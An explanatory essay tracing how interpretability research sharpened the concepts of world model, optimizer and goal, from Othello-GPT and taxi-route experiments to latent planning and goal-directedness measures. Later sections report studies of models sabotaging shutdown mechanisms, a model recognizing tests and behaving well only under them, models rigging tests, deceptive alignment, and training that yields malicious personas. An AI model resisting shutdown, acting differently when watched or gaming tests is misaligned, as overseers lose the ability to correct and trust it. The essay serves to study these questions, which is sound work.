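But the processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used the belief states or how it updated them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extended the result to open-source language models that read sequences from such processes in their prompts. Linear probes could recover the belief state, and changing it affected the models' next-token predictions. However, the next-token prediction is a linear function of the belief state, so the interventions may have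 worked only by changing the part of the representation that encodes that prediction. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) raises the broader objection that experiments on artificial sequences do not show that transformers track belief states in ordinary language.

### Taxi routes through an impossible city

A network can also predict well and pass a probe test without a consistent model of its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. Nearly all the turns they produced were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the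 time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with 91% accuracy.

A program's ability to make legal moves is weak evidence that it has a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

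They therefore used two longer tests. In the compression test, two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination. The same journeys are possible from there, so the network should allow the same continuations after both routes. The network trained on shortest routes did so in only 10% of cases, and the one trained on random walks in 50%. In the distinction test, the taxis are in different situations, and the network should recognize the continuations that are possible for one but not the other. The first network recognized 20% of these and the second recognized all of them.

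Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the second network's routes, and it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they introduced errors into correct routes at the same rate and reconstructed a map from those. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not explain the impossible streets and flyovers in the network's map.

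The compression test is strict, since one disagreement in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail. The result also depends on the threshold for how probable a turn must be to count as allowed, which was 1% in the main results. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network passed the compression test 99% of the time but recognized only 11% of the distinguishing continuations. The detour experiment does not depend on this threshold. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 97% of journeys when they replaced half the turns. It did better than the shortest-route network on both tests and on detours, though its larger and more varied training data may explain all three results.

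The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored at least 98% on both of the longer tests. The version trained on championship games scored zero on compression, although a flexible probe could read its board with about 90% accuracy. Reading a state off a network evidently doesn't show that the network treats that state consistently.

### A different law of gravity for every galaxy

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed another standard, based on what a network falls back on when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of where the planets would go next were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law says that

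force ∝ *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. According to one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which does not involve distance at all. When a model received the true positions, velocities and masses as input, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

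They ran a similar test on Othello. They trained networks further on small, random tasks that depended only on the board, and checked whether two games that led to the same board got the same answer. A transformer that had learned to play Othello scored 0.70, about the same as one that started these tasks with random weights. When they trained networks to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks seemed to favour the parts of the board they needed to predict moves.

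This result is compatible with the excellent score for random-game Othello-GPT a year earlier, because the two tests measure different properties. A network can track the board consistently without relying on it to choose moves for a new task. Whether such a network "has a world model" depends on which property one means.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the 2025 experiment represented positions. That experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the network had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up.

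What the network learned then depended on how far back it could look. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it represented the gravitational force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δ*t*

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

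and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. The simulated orbits were simpler than those in the 2025 experiment, with a single planet and a fixed sun. But the result shows that a network can have an accurate model of its data and still fail a test for Newton's laws, since Kepler's ellipses describe the same orbits. A researcher who tests for "the" world model has already chosen one of several correct descriptions.

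### Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the people who created Othello-GPT, tried to settle what the term should mean. They write that they had seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they wanted criteria that people could test by experiment. These researchers had spent years looking inside networks, and they were doing deconfusion, although they didn't call it that.

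Let *w* be the state of the world and *o*(*w*) what the network observes of it. Let *f* be the network's calculation up to some layer. That layer contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* that reads the activations, and a simple description *d* of the world, such that

*g*(*f*(*o*(*w*))) = *d*(*w*)

at least approximately. For Othello-GPT, *w* is the game, *o*(*w*) is the list of moves, *g* is a linear probe and *d*(*w*) says whether each square is mine, yours or empty. The word "simple" is essential, because without it one could choose a *g* that does all the work. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave researchers to specify which functions count. They admit that for the real world this may come down to descriptions that a person can understand, which is a vague category.

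The basic definition has trivial cases, so they add further conditions:

- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to rate the mood of a review will obviously represent mood.
- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it.
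- It is *local* if these relations hold only for some states of the world. They suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

Othello-GPT's board meets most of these conditions. A linear probe does much worse on a network with random weights, many different boards share the same legal moves, and changing the represented board changes the network's predictions. The board is probably not causally complete, given the shortcuts the network uses late in the game.

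The requirement that a model be learned has mattered most for language models. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that one can read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from a language model's activations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found much of the same information in static word embeddings, an older and simpler method that gives each word one list of numbers based on which words occur near it. Language models did better on several tasks, but where the study could examine the advantage, it lay mostly in putting a place in the right country or a person in the right century, not in the finer ordering that a map or timeline would provide. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how a map can arise this way. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are,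 so word counts already contain a rough map.

The definition deliberately covers only the state of the world, not the effects of actions, and does not settle whether a network understands anything. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng had cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models, which he connected to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the interventions show a board representation with a role in prediction, and that calling it a world model adds no evidence of anything more. The definition also leaves open Soares's 2018 question about representations of reality, because it allows the "world" to be a chessboard as well as a forest.

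### A theorem about general agents

In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means something that predicts the effects of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber popularized this sense in *World Models* (2018). They trained a large network to predict what would happen in a simulated environment, and a small controller to choose actions using the large network. They built the world model as a separate part, so nobody had to search for it.

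Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't be competent at a wide enough range of goals without such knowledge, even if nobody built it in. The proof uses questions that work like bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press the red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or to press the blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. The robot can't change the odds, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. When *k* is 6, blue is better, with a 65% chance of success. When *k* is 7, red is better, with a 62% chance. The point where a competent robot switches from blue to red shows that the door opens about 70% of the time. Similar questions can be asked about every action in every state.

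Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let δ be the agent's failure rate, measured relative to the best possible agent. If this rate holds for every goal made up of at most *n* steps, one can recover *P* from the agent's choices with an error of no more than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the door example, with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain one.

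The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, rules that do not change, and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed these last two assumptions, though for agents that act at random the failure rate has to be below one half and the recovered model is less accurate. Real agents will often fail completely at some goals, which breaks the condition on δ. Richens and colleagues tested this with an agent in an artificial environment of 20 states. The agent failed at some goals, but they could still recover a good model as long as its average failure rate was low.

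The taxi results are consistent with the theorem because the network trained on shortest routes was not a general agent in the required sense. It could reach many destinations but could not cope with detours. Generality is a demanding condition, and the theorem does not establish which existing systems meet it.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, or that the model exists as a separate part. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model in this sense, because one could recover the probabilities from its entries. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take the opposite view of a similar case, and think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of noughts and crosses if it only looks up each position in a table. This repeats the disagreement about whether a network that plays from memory is an optimizer.

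Richens and colleagues add that the interpretability method risks being circular. Researchers change the board represented inside a network, check that its moves change to match, and count this as evidence of a world model. But an agent that responds sensibly to every such change must already have a causal model. This criticism seems too harsh for Othello-GPT, because the network could easily have failed the test but passed.

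### The senses now in use

*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers have begun to agree on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. It distinguishes this from the reinforcement-learning sense of the term. Researchers outside interpretability agree less on the definition, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

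These distinctions came only partly from looking inside networks. Doing so showed that the labels used for Othello were wrong and confirmed the prediction about belief states. The evidence of incoherent worlds came mainly from testing behaviour, and the result about general agents came from a proof. Even so, people who disagree about whether a network has a world model can now say which property they mean and how to test for it.

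| What "world model" means | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A part built to predict the effects of actions | Compare its predictions with what happens, or train a controller to use it | The simulator in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* |
| A state that one can read from the activations | Train a simple probe, and compare it with probes on the input and on a random network | Othello-GPT's board, with 99.6% accuracy (Nanda and colleagues) |
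| A state that the network uses | Change it and see whether the output changes to match | Othello-GPT's board, with 0.12 errors instead of 2.68 (Li and colleagues) |
| Probabilities over hidden states | Calculate the correct probabilities and look for them in the activations | The fractal found by Shai and colleagues |
| A consistent set of places or positions | Check that routes to the same state allow the same continuations, and routes to different states do not | Passed by random-game Othello-GPT, failed by the taxi networks (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) |
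| Structure that the network relies on when it learns a new task | Train it further on small tasks that depend only on the state | Failed by the orbit network (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) |
| Knowledge of the effects of actions that one can recover from an agent's choices | Give the agent either-or goals and see where its choice switches | Proved for agents that are competent at enough long goals (Richens and colleagues) |

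## 2022 to 2026: what looking inside did to the concepts of optimizer and goal

Researchers can check what they find inside Othello-GPT against the actual board, but they have no independent record of what a network is searching for or trying to bring about. Inspecting networks has therefore clarified "optimizer" and "goal" less than it has clarified "world model", and argument and behavioural tests have contributed more.

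### What would search look like in a transformer?

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022), then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to work out what to look for to find a mesa-optimizer in a language model. They had trouble applying either existing definition. Flint's definition, a tendency to move towards a small target from many starting points, covers too much when applied to a network's internal calculations. An image classifier takes an enormous range of pictures and narrows each one down, layer by layer, to a single label, but hardly anyone would call it an optimizer. The 2019 definition, based on internal search, at least has clear examples, such as chess programs that examine a tree of moves. But NicholasKees and janus doubted that a search learned by gradient descent would resemble them.

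Hand-written search programs usually generate complete candidates and score them, but people often search in other ways. Someone planning a long trip may realize that any plan will involve a flight, and so think about getting to the airport before comparing itineraries. A chess player may look for threats instead of moves. Choosing one of 1,024 possible itineraries takes 10 bits of optimization, and noticing that only 32 of them leave from the nearest airport supplies 5 of those bits before any comparison. Someone who looked inside such a planner for a list of scored itineraries might find none, even though the planner is searching by any ordinary standard.

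The design of transformers also limits what kinds of search they can learn. While a transformer computes one token, information passes through a fixed number of layers and never returns to an earlier one, so the transformer cannot run a search with many consecutive steps. Because layers do not share weights, a network that evaluates options in ten different layers would have to learn its evaluation method ten times.

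NicholasKees and janus suggested looking for the target of a search, which researchers should be able to find and replace if the search is general-purpose. But finding it could be hard. For example, a probe trained to detect "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero might be responding to the number of pieces left on the board. A negative result would also rule out very little, because a network might evaluate candidate moves in a form that the method can't detect.

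*Searching for Search* contains no experiments, and its authors said they still felt confused. A later post, *Searching for Searching for Search*, called the project "conceptually fraught to the point that it may not be worth pursuing".

### Computing an answer or remembering one

Beren Millidge, who also worked at Conjecture in 2022, described what a capable network might be doing if it was not searching. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge borrowed a distinction from statistics. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each problem when the problem arrives. An amortised optimizer learns in advance how to get from problems to answers, and then applies what it has learned. The learning takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

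Finding a route shows the difference. Suppose a town has four junctions, A, B, C and D. The drive takes 2 minutes from A to B, 2 from B to C, 1 from C to D, 5 from A to C, and 6 from B to D. A direct optimizer that has to get from A to D adds up the possibilities:

| Route | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 |
| A, C, D | 6 |
| A, B, D | 8 |
| A, C, B, D | 13 |

It picks the first. An amortised optimizer could instead have a learned table that gives the next junction for each of the 12 combinations of current junction and destination. For a driver going to D, the entry at A is B, and the entry at B is C. The driver takes the same route, but the optimizer hasn't compared any times.

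If the road between B and C closes and somebody updates the map, the direct optimizer switches to the 6-minute route through C. The table still sends the driver to B and then towards the closed road. A city with 1,000 junctions needs a table of 999,000 entries, which takes about 28 hours to fill in if each entry takes a tenth of a second of search. After that, though, the table gives every answer almost instantly.

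A neural network is more flexible than a table because it can generalize to new problems. For example, a network trained on many road closures might cope with a new one. Millidge argued that an amortised optimizer depends entirely on generalizing well, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing time can do something completely unlike its past behavior. Millidge therefore thought amortised systems were probably safer. The network that learned shortest taxi routes in Manhattan and failed after a few detours behaved much more like the table than like the search.

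Many systems are hybrids. AlphaGo uses learned judgements to decide which moves its search should examine, and people drive a familiar route by habit but plan when they find it blocked. In Millidge's terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that forms inside a network trained to be an amortised one. This is close to the 2019 definition, so the distinction does not make "search" much clearer, though it does name the main alternative to search. Millidge also asked where a search takes place. It could happen within a single forward pass (one run through the layers to produce one token) or across many passes, as when a model writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Millidge thought the fixed number of layers made a powerful search within one pass difficult, and regarded written step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization.

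More recent behavioural tests complicate that last idea. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates language models' performance on planning problems into two abilities, structural enumeration and operational ability. Structural enumeration is the ability to handle a large space of possible states, and it is the closer of the two to classical search. Operational ability rose steeply with model size and with step-by-step prompting, while structural enumeration hardly changed with size and fell slightly with written reasoning. Models can evidently improve at planning problems without improving at the part that most resembles search.

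### Planning to say "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked inside networks for something more specific than search. By their definition, a language model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some word or idea *t* that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to produce *t* at some point after the very next token.
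- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that makes *t* fit.

They required causal evidence because output can be predictable without any planning, as with a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model meets the first condition. It probably fails the second, because it would have written "is" next whatever the capital was called.

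One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five usually chose correctly when the correct article was "a", the more common one. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

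To find out why, the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder is an additional network that imitates one layer of neurons in the model using many features, only a few of which are active at a time, so each is easier to interpret. When the models reached "is", features for "accountant" were already active. Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had gotten right. In cases they had gotten wrong, multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the "accountant" features acted partly through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

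A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the next word will be "1". Smaller models could work out that one dog remained but did not use that answer to choose the verb, and could still write "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming couplets require a model to plan further ahead. Researchers at Anthropic had given Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found a "rabbit" feature that controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and boosted those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward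 planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines that the models had written under this influence. If those lines had prepared for the new rhyme, a model steered towards it should have done better at completing them than at completing the original lines. It did about equally well on both. In most couplets, the models seem to write the second line with little preparation and retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line only near the end. The larger models did show a little local planning, in which features for a word such as "night" could lead them to write "in the night".

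These results don't fit the 2019 definition of an optimizer well. In the "accountant" case, the model explicitly represents a target, and the target brings about a step that leads to it. But the experiment doesn't show the model comparing "accountant" with other nouns and scoring them, so there is no evidence of search. The model therefore doesn't qualify under the 2019 definition, even though it lets a later outcome determine an earlier step, as people expected optimizers to do. Having a target, acting on it, working backwards from it and comparing alternatives are separate properties, and a model can have some without the others.

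The definition also classifies whole systems, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found "piecemeal planning abilities" with different mechanisms for articles and couplets. They suspect that a network learns each kind of planning only when doing so reduces the loss enough. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a network is an optimizer. Inspection helped clarify the concepts, since the experiment on Haiku inspired the two conditions and the experiments on Qwen-3 showed that a model can meet one without the other. But those experiments covered only simple tasks and one family of models, all small by 2026 standards. Hanna and Ameisen think training by reward could put more pressure on models to plan, because a model's earlier choices then affect the situations it faces later.

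### A goal as something that improves prediction

Dennett's standard for having a goal is behavioural. An internal definition instead requires something inside the system to represent an outcome and steer the system towards it. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts Dennett's idea in exact form. For a single choice among *k* actions, the goal-directedness of a system towards a utility function *U* is

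MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*a* | *s*)] − log(1/*k*)

Here *a* is the action the system takes in situation *s*, E is the average over what it actually does, and π_β is a prediction based on the supposed goal. It gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

At β = 0 the prediction is random, and a larger β means more reliable pursuit of *U*. The formula takes the score of the β that predicts best and subtracts the score of a random guess. For a series of decisions, it adds up the terms. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction is as random as it can be for a given level of success, so it assumes nothing else about the system.

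Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also says 80%, and its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

using natural logarithms. A random guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always turns right scores zero. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but supposing that it wants cheese does not help to predict it.

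The measure avoids the flaw Wentworth found in Shimi's earlier formula. Adding 90 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative.

Like Flint's definition, the measure does not distinguish a chess program that searches from a network that has memorized the same moves. It can also fail to distinguish between two goals. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for wanting to go right. The CoinRun agent presented the same problem until researchers moved the coin. An internal definition might separate such goals sooner, but Rajcic and Søgaard describe the attempt as "probing for the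 presence of unspecified objectives", which is the same circularity objection.

### Reward and the little person inside

Much of the early argument about internal goals assumed that a system trained by reward would come to want reward. Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) by looking at what reward does during training. In a simple algorithm of the kind he had in mind, the network takes an action *a* in situation *s*, receives a reward *R*, and the computer changes the weights θ:

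new θ = θ + η × *R* × (gradient of log π(*a* | *s*))

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to the action. Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of rubbish or ignore it, and training adjusts one score for each action. With η = 1, if the robot picks up the rubbish and gets a reward of 1, the probability of picking it up next time rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. If the reward is 0, the probability stays at 0.5. The reward sets the size of the adjustment, but the robot doesn't have to represent reward.

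People often reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner argued that it selects equally strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, aiming to put rubbish in the bin earns as much reward as aiming to get reward. He proposed telling the two aims apart by whether the system reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He expected a capable agent that cared about binning rubbish to leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would change what the agent cared about.

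In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" algorithms, in which the system learns how to act without planning through a model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Millidge's distinction resolves part of this disagreement. A direct optimizer such as AIXI chooses actions by the reward it expects from them, while an amortized one repeats and generalizes what earned reward before. The rest of the disagreement is an empirical question about which description fits modern systems. Evidence that a model rigs a test does not settle that question, because the model may be seeking reward or may have acquired a habit of rigging tests.

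Turner later questioned whether a network has a single goal at all. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity* is a dialogue between him and Oliver Sourbut, held in December 2023 and published about a year later. Deceptive alignment is when a system pretends to share its developers' aims because pretending serves an aim of its own. "Homuncularity" refers to the homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head. Turner accepted that language models do some planning within a forward pass, and that people can prompt or train a model to deceive. He doubted that a network has one hidden goal that persists across situations, so that it thinks about making paperclips even while helping with someone's mathematics homework. A common argument for such a goal is that it is simpler to learn than separate machinery for every task. Turner called this extremely weak evidence. He said examples of deceptive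 behaviour didn't help either, because theories without a homunculus also predict them.

Sourbut thought that arguments from simplicity and from human minds gave some evidence, though weak, for shared planning machinery. He suggested that a network might contain a general procedure for planning, and that the context might determine whose plan it is and what it is for. Later training might keep one character active most of the time, which would partly bring back the homunculus. He also found that people used "deceptive alignment" for different claims. In the broadest sense, something plans for one outcome while going along with a person who wants another. Narrower senses add that the planner is inside the network, or that it wants the same outcome in every context, and neither addition implies the other. Turner said these distinctions had sharpened his own.

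One critic thought Turner was attacking a position few people held, since most of those he named had worried about systems trained to achieve outcomes, not those trained only to predict text. Another replied that many people did make the claim. Either way, Turner's objection to the simplicity argument is sound, but it doesn't settle what training by reward over long tasks will produce. The dialogue clarified its subject by argument alone, and both men said nobody knew how the planning worked inside the network.

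### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have interrupted their work on a series of mathematics problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, used a similar set-up to test whether this behavior reflects a desire to survive, as many people would describe it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. On its third request, it learned that the next one would shut down its machine, so obeying meant failing the task. The researchers counted any response except immediately making the next request as a failure to comply.

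| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 attempts each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read Gemini's written reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply, this reasoning was typically about needing to finish the task or save its progress, and often about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. They concluded that the behaviour came more from unclear instructions than from a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere.

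Palisade's results are harder to dismiss. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, some of OpenAI's models resisted shutdown even when told that allowing it "should take priority over literally any other instruction". *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which compliance depended on the instruction's wording and even its position in the prompt. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts, they worked less well than its own. Both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, but such sensitivity to wording is evidence against a strong one.

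A commenter objected that the study had missed the point. Theorists had long predicted that a system would avoid being shut down because it can't finish its task if it is off, and a clear instruction might outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that this was self-preservation tied to one task, and that the results could be explained without a general tendency. The commenter saw no real difference, since a system that applied the same reasoning to more tasks would end up with the general tendency. The two agreed about most of what the model had done. The exchange was useful because "the model wants to survive" had covered three different explanations, which were that the model valued survival for its own sake, that it needed to stay on to finish a task, and that it misunderstood what the user wanted. Although the researchers were on an interpretability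 team, they separated these explanations by changing the prompt and reading the model's reasoning, without examining any activations.

### Goals that belong to a character

Sourbut ended the 2023 dialogue with the slogan "the model is not (necessarily) the agent". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops a similar idea and traces it to several earlier writers, including janus. A network that learns to predict stories, speeches and arguments has to represent what the people in them believe and want, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that one. On this account, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, as one might ask about a character in a novel, without supposing that the network wants anything.

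The account explains some surprising results. Training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code. An assistant that sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, whereas one that does so on request is following instructions, so the two kinds of training point to different characters. There is also evidence from inside networks, where *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 275 roles, such as editor and jester, in the activations of three models. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant sits at one end of an axis, close to helpful human professionals, and that the axis exists before a model is trained as an assistant.

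They leave open whether personas explain everything. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only as a mask, or it might be more like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. When a model does something that fits no character, such as denying that 3 + 5 = 8 and then correcting itself, they attribute it to the network portraying the Assistant poorly. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but it makes the account hard to refute.

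In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in the activations of two models. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from the choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict this from the activations. On new tasks, the predictions for Gemma-3-27B correlated with its preferences at 0.87. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's changed how often Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%.

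They then prompted Gemma to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmful responses much lower than harmless ones for the Assistant, but it scored them higher for the evil character. A probe trained on a separate program's representation of the same text did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to explain the change. The Assistant's preferences correlated with the evil character's at −0.15, but the Assistant's probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's preferences at +0.24. This weak correlation suggests that the two characters share some machinery for representing what they favour while favouring different things, much as Sourbut had suggested for planning. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences common to all the characters, which one might expect if they were masks on a single agent, and found no clear sign of one.

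Behaviour is enough to show that an evil character chooses different tasks, but researchers had to look inside the network to learn whether it represents those choices in the same way. The finding is about preferences between tasks, though, and a preference need not involve a plan. The probe's direction also did not control choices in the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers compared that model's Assistant with a sadistic character created by further training instead of a prompt, a probe for one was useless for the other.

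Even the Assistant may not be quite the same character in every language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the directions representing it in different languages, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity to English was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.71 for those with little. This matters for reading a model's goals from its activations. Gilg and colleagues point out that researchers train their probes on a particular range of characters, and a model that deceives people in practice may be playing a character outside that range.

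## 2025 to 2026: should interpretability aim at understanding or at usefulness?

How much effort interpretability researchers put into clarifying concepts such as "goal" depends partly on what they think their field is for. Within a week of each other in December 2025, Neel Nanda argued that people should judge interpretability by whether it helps with measurable safety problems, while Leo Gao defended the older ambition of understanding networks completely. Neither researcher made clarifying such concepts a main aim.

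### What Nanda's team gave up

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he had already stopped hoping to reverse-engineer AI models fully. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that his team had dropped this aim. Its members were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and their methods coped badly with large models that reason at length and use tools. Self-repair also makes interventions hard to interpret. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts often make up for the loss.

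One case that influenced the team came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team took a single pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting ordinary use, and calculated the difference between the activations they produced:

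*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(ordinary use)

Subtracting this "steering vector" while the model worked made it less likely to treat its situation as a test, and misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The vector *v* might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it might cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team thought this unlikely here but worth checking. Lindsey's team did this work with a very incomplete understanding of the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the next day, Nanda said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this purpose.

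The other main case was the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one recognizable concept. The team measured how closely these sums matched the original activations. The match improved, but nobody could say how much that mattered. The team learned more when it tried to use the dictionaries. It had predicted that classifiers built from dictionary entries would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. If researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple methods worked better. The dictionaries were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model knows any facts about a given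 person.

This difference matters for deconfusion because someone who is confused about a concept doesn't know exactly what to look for. A test that rewards detecting a concept people have already specified will undervalue methods that might show them they specified it badly.

### Would a clearer concept count as progress?

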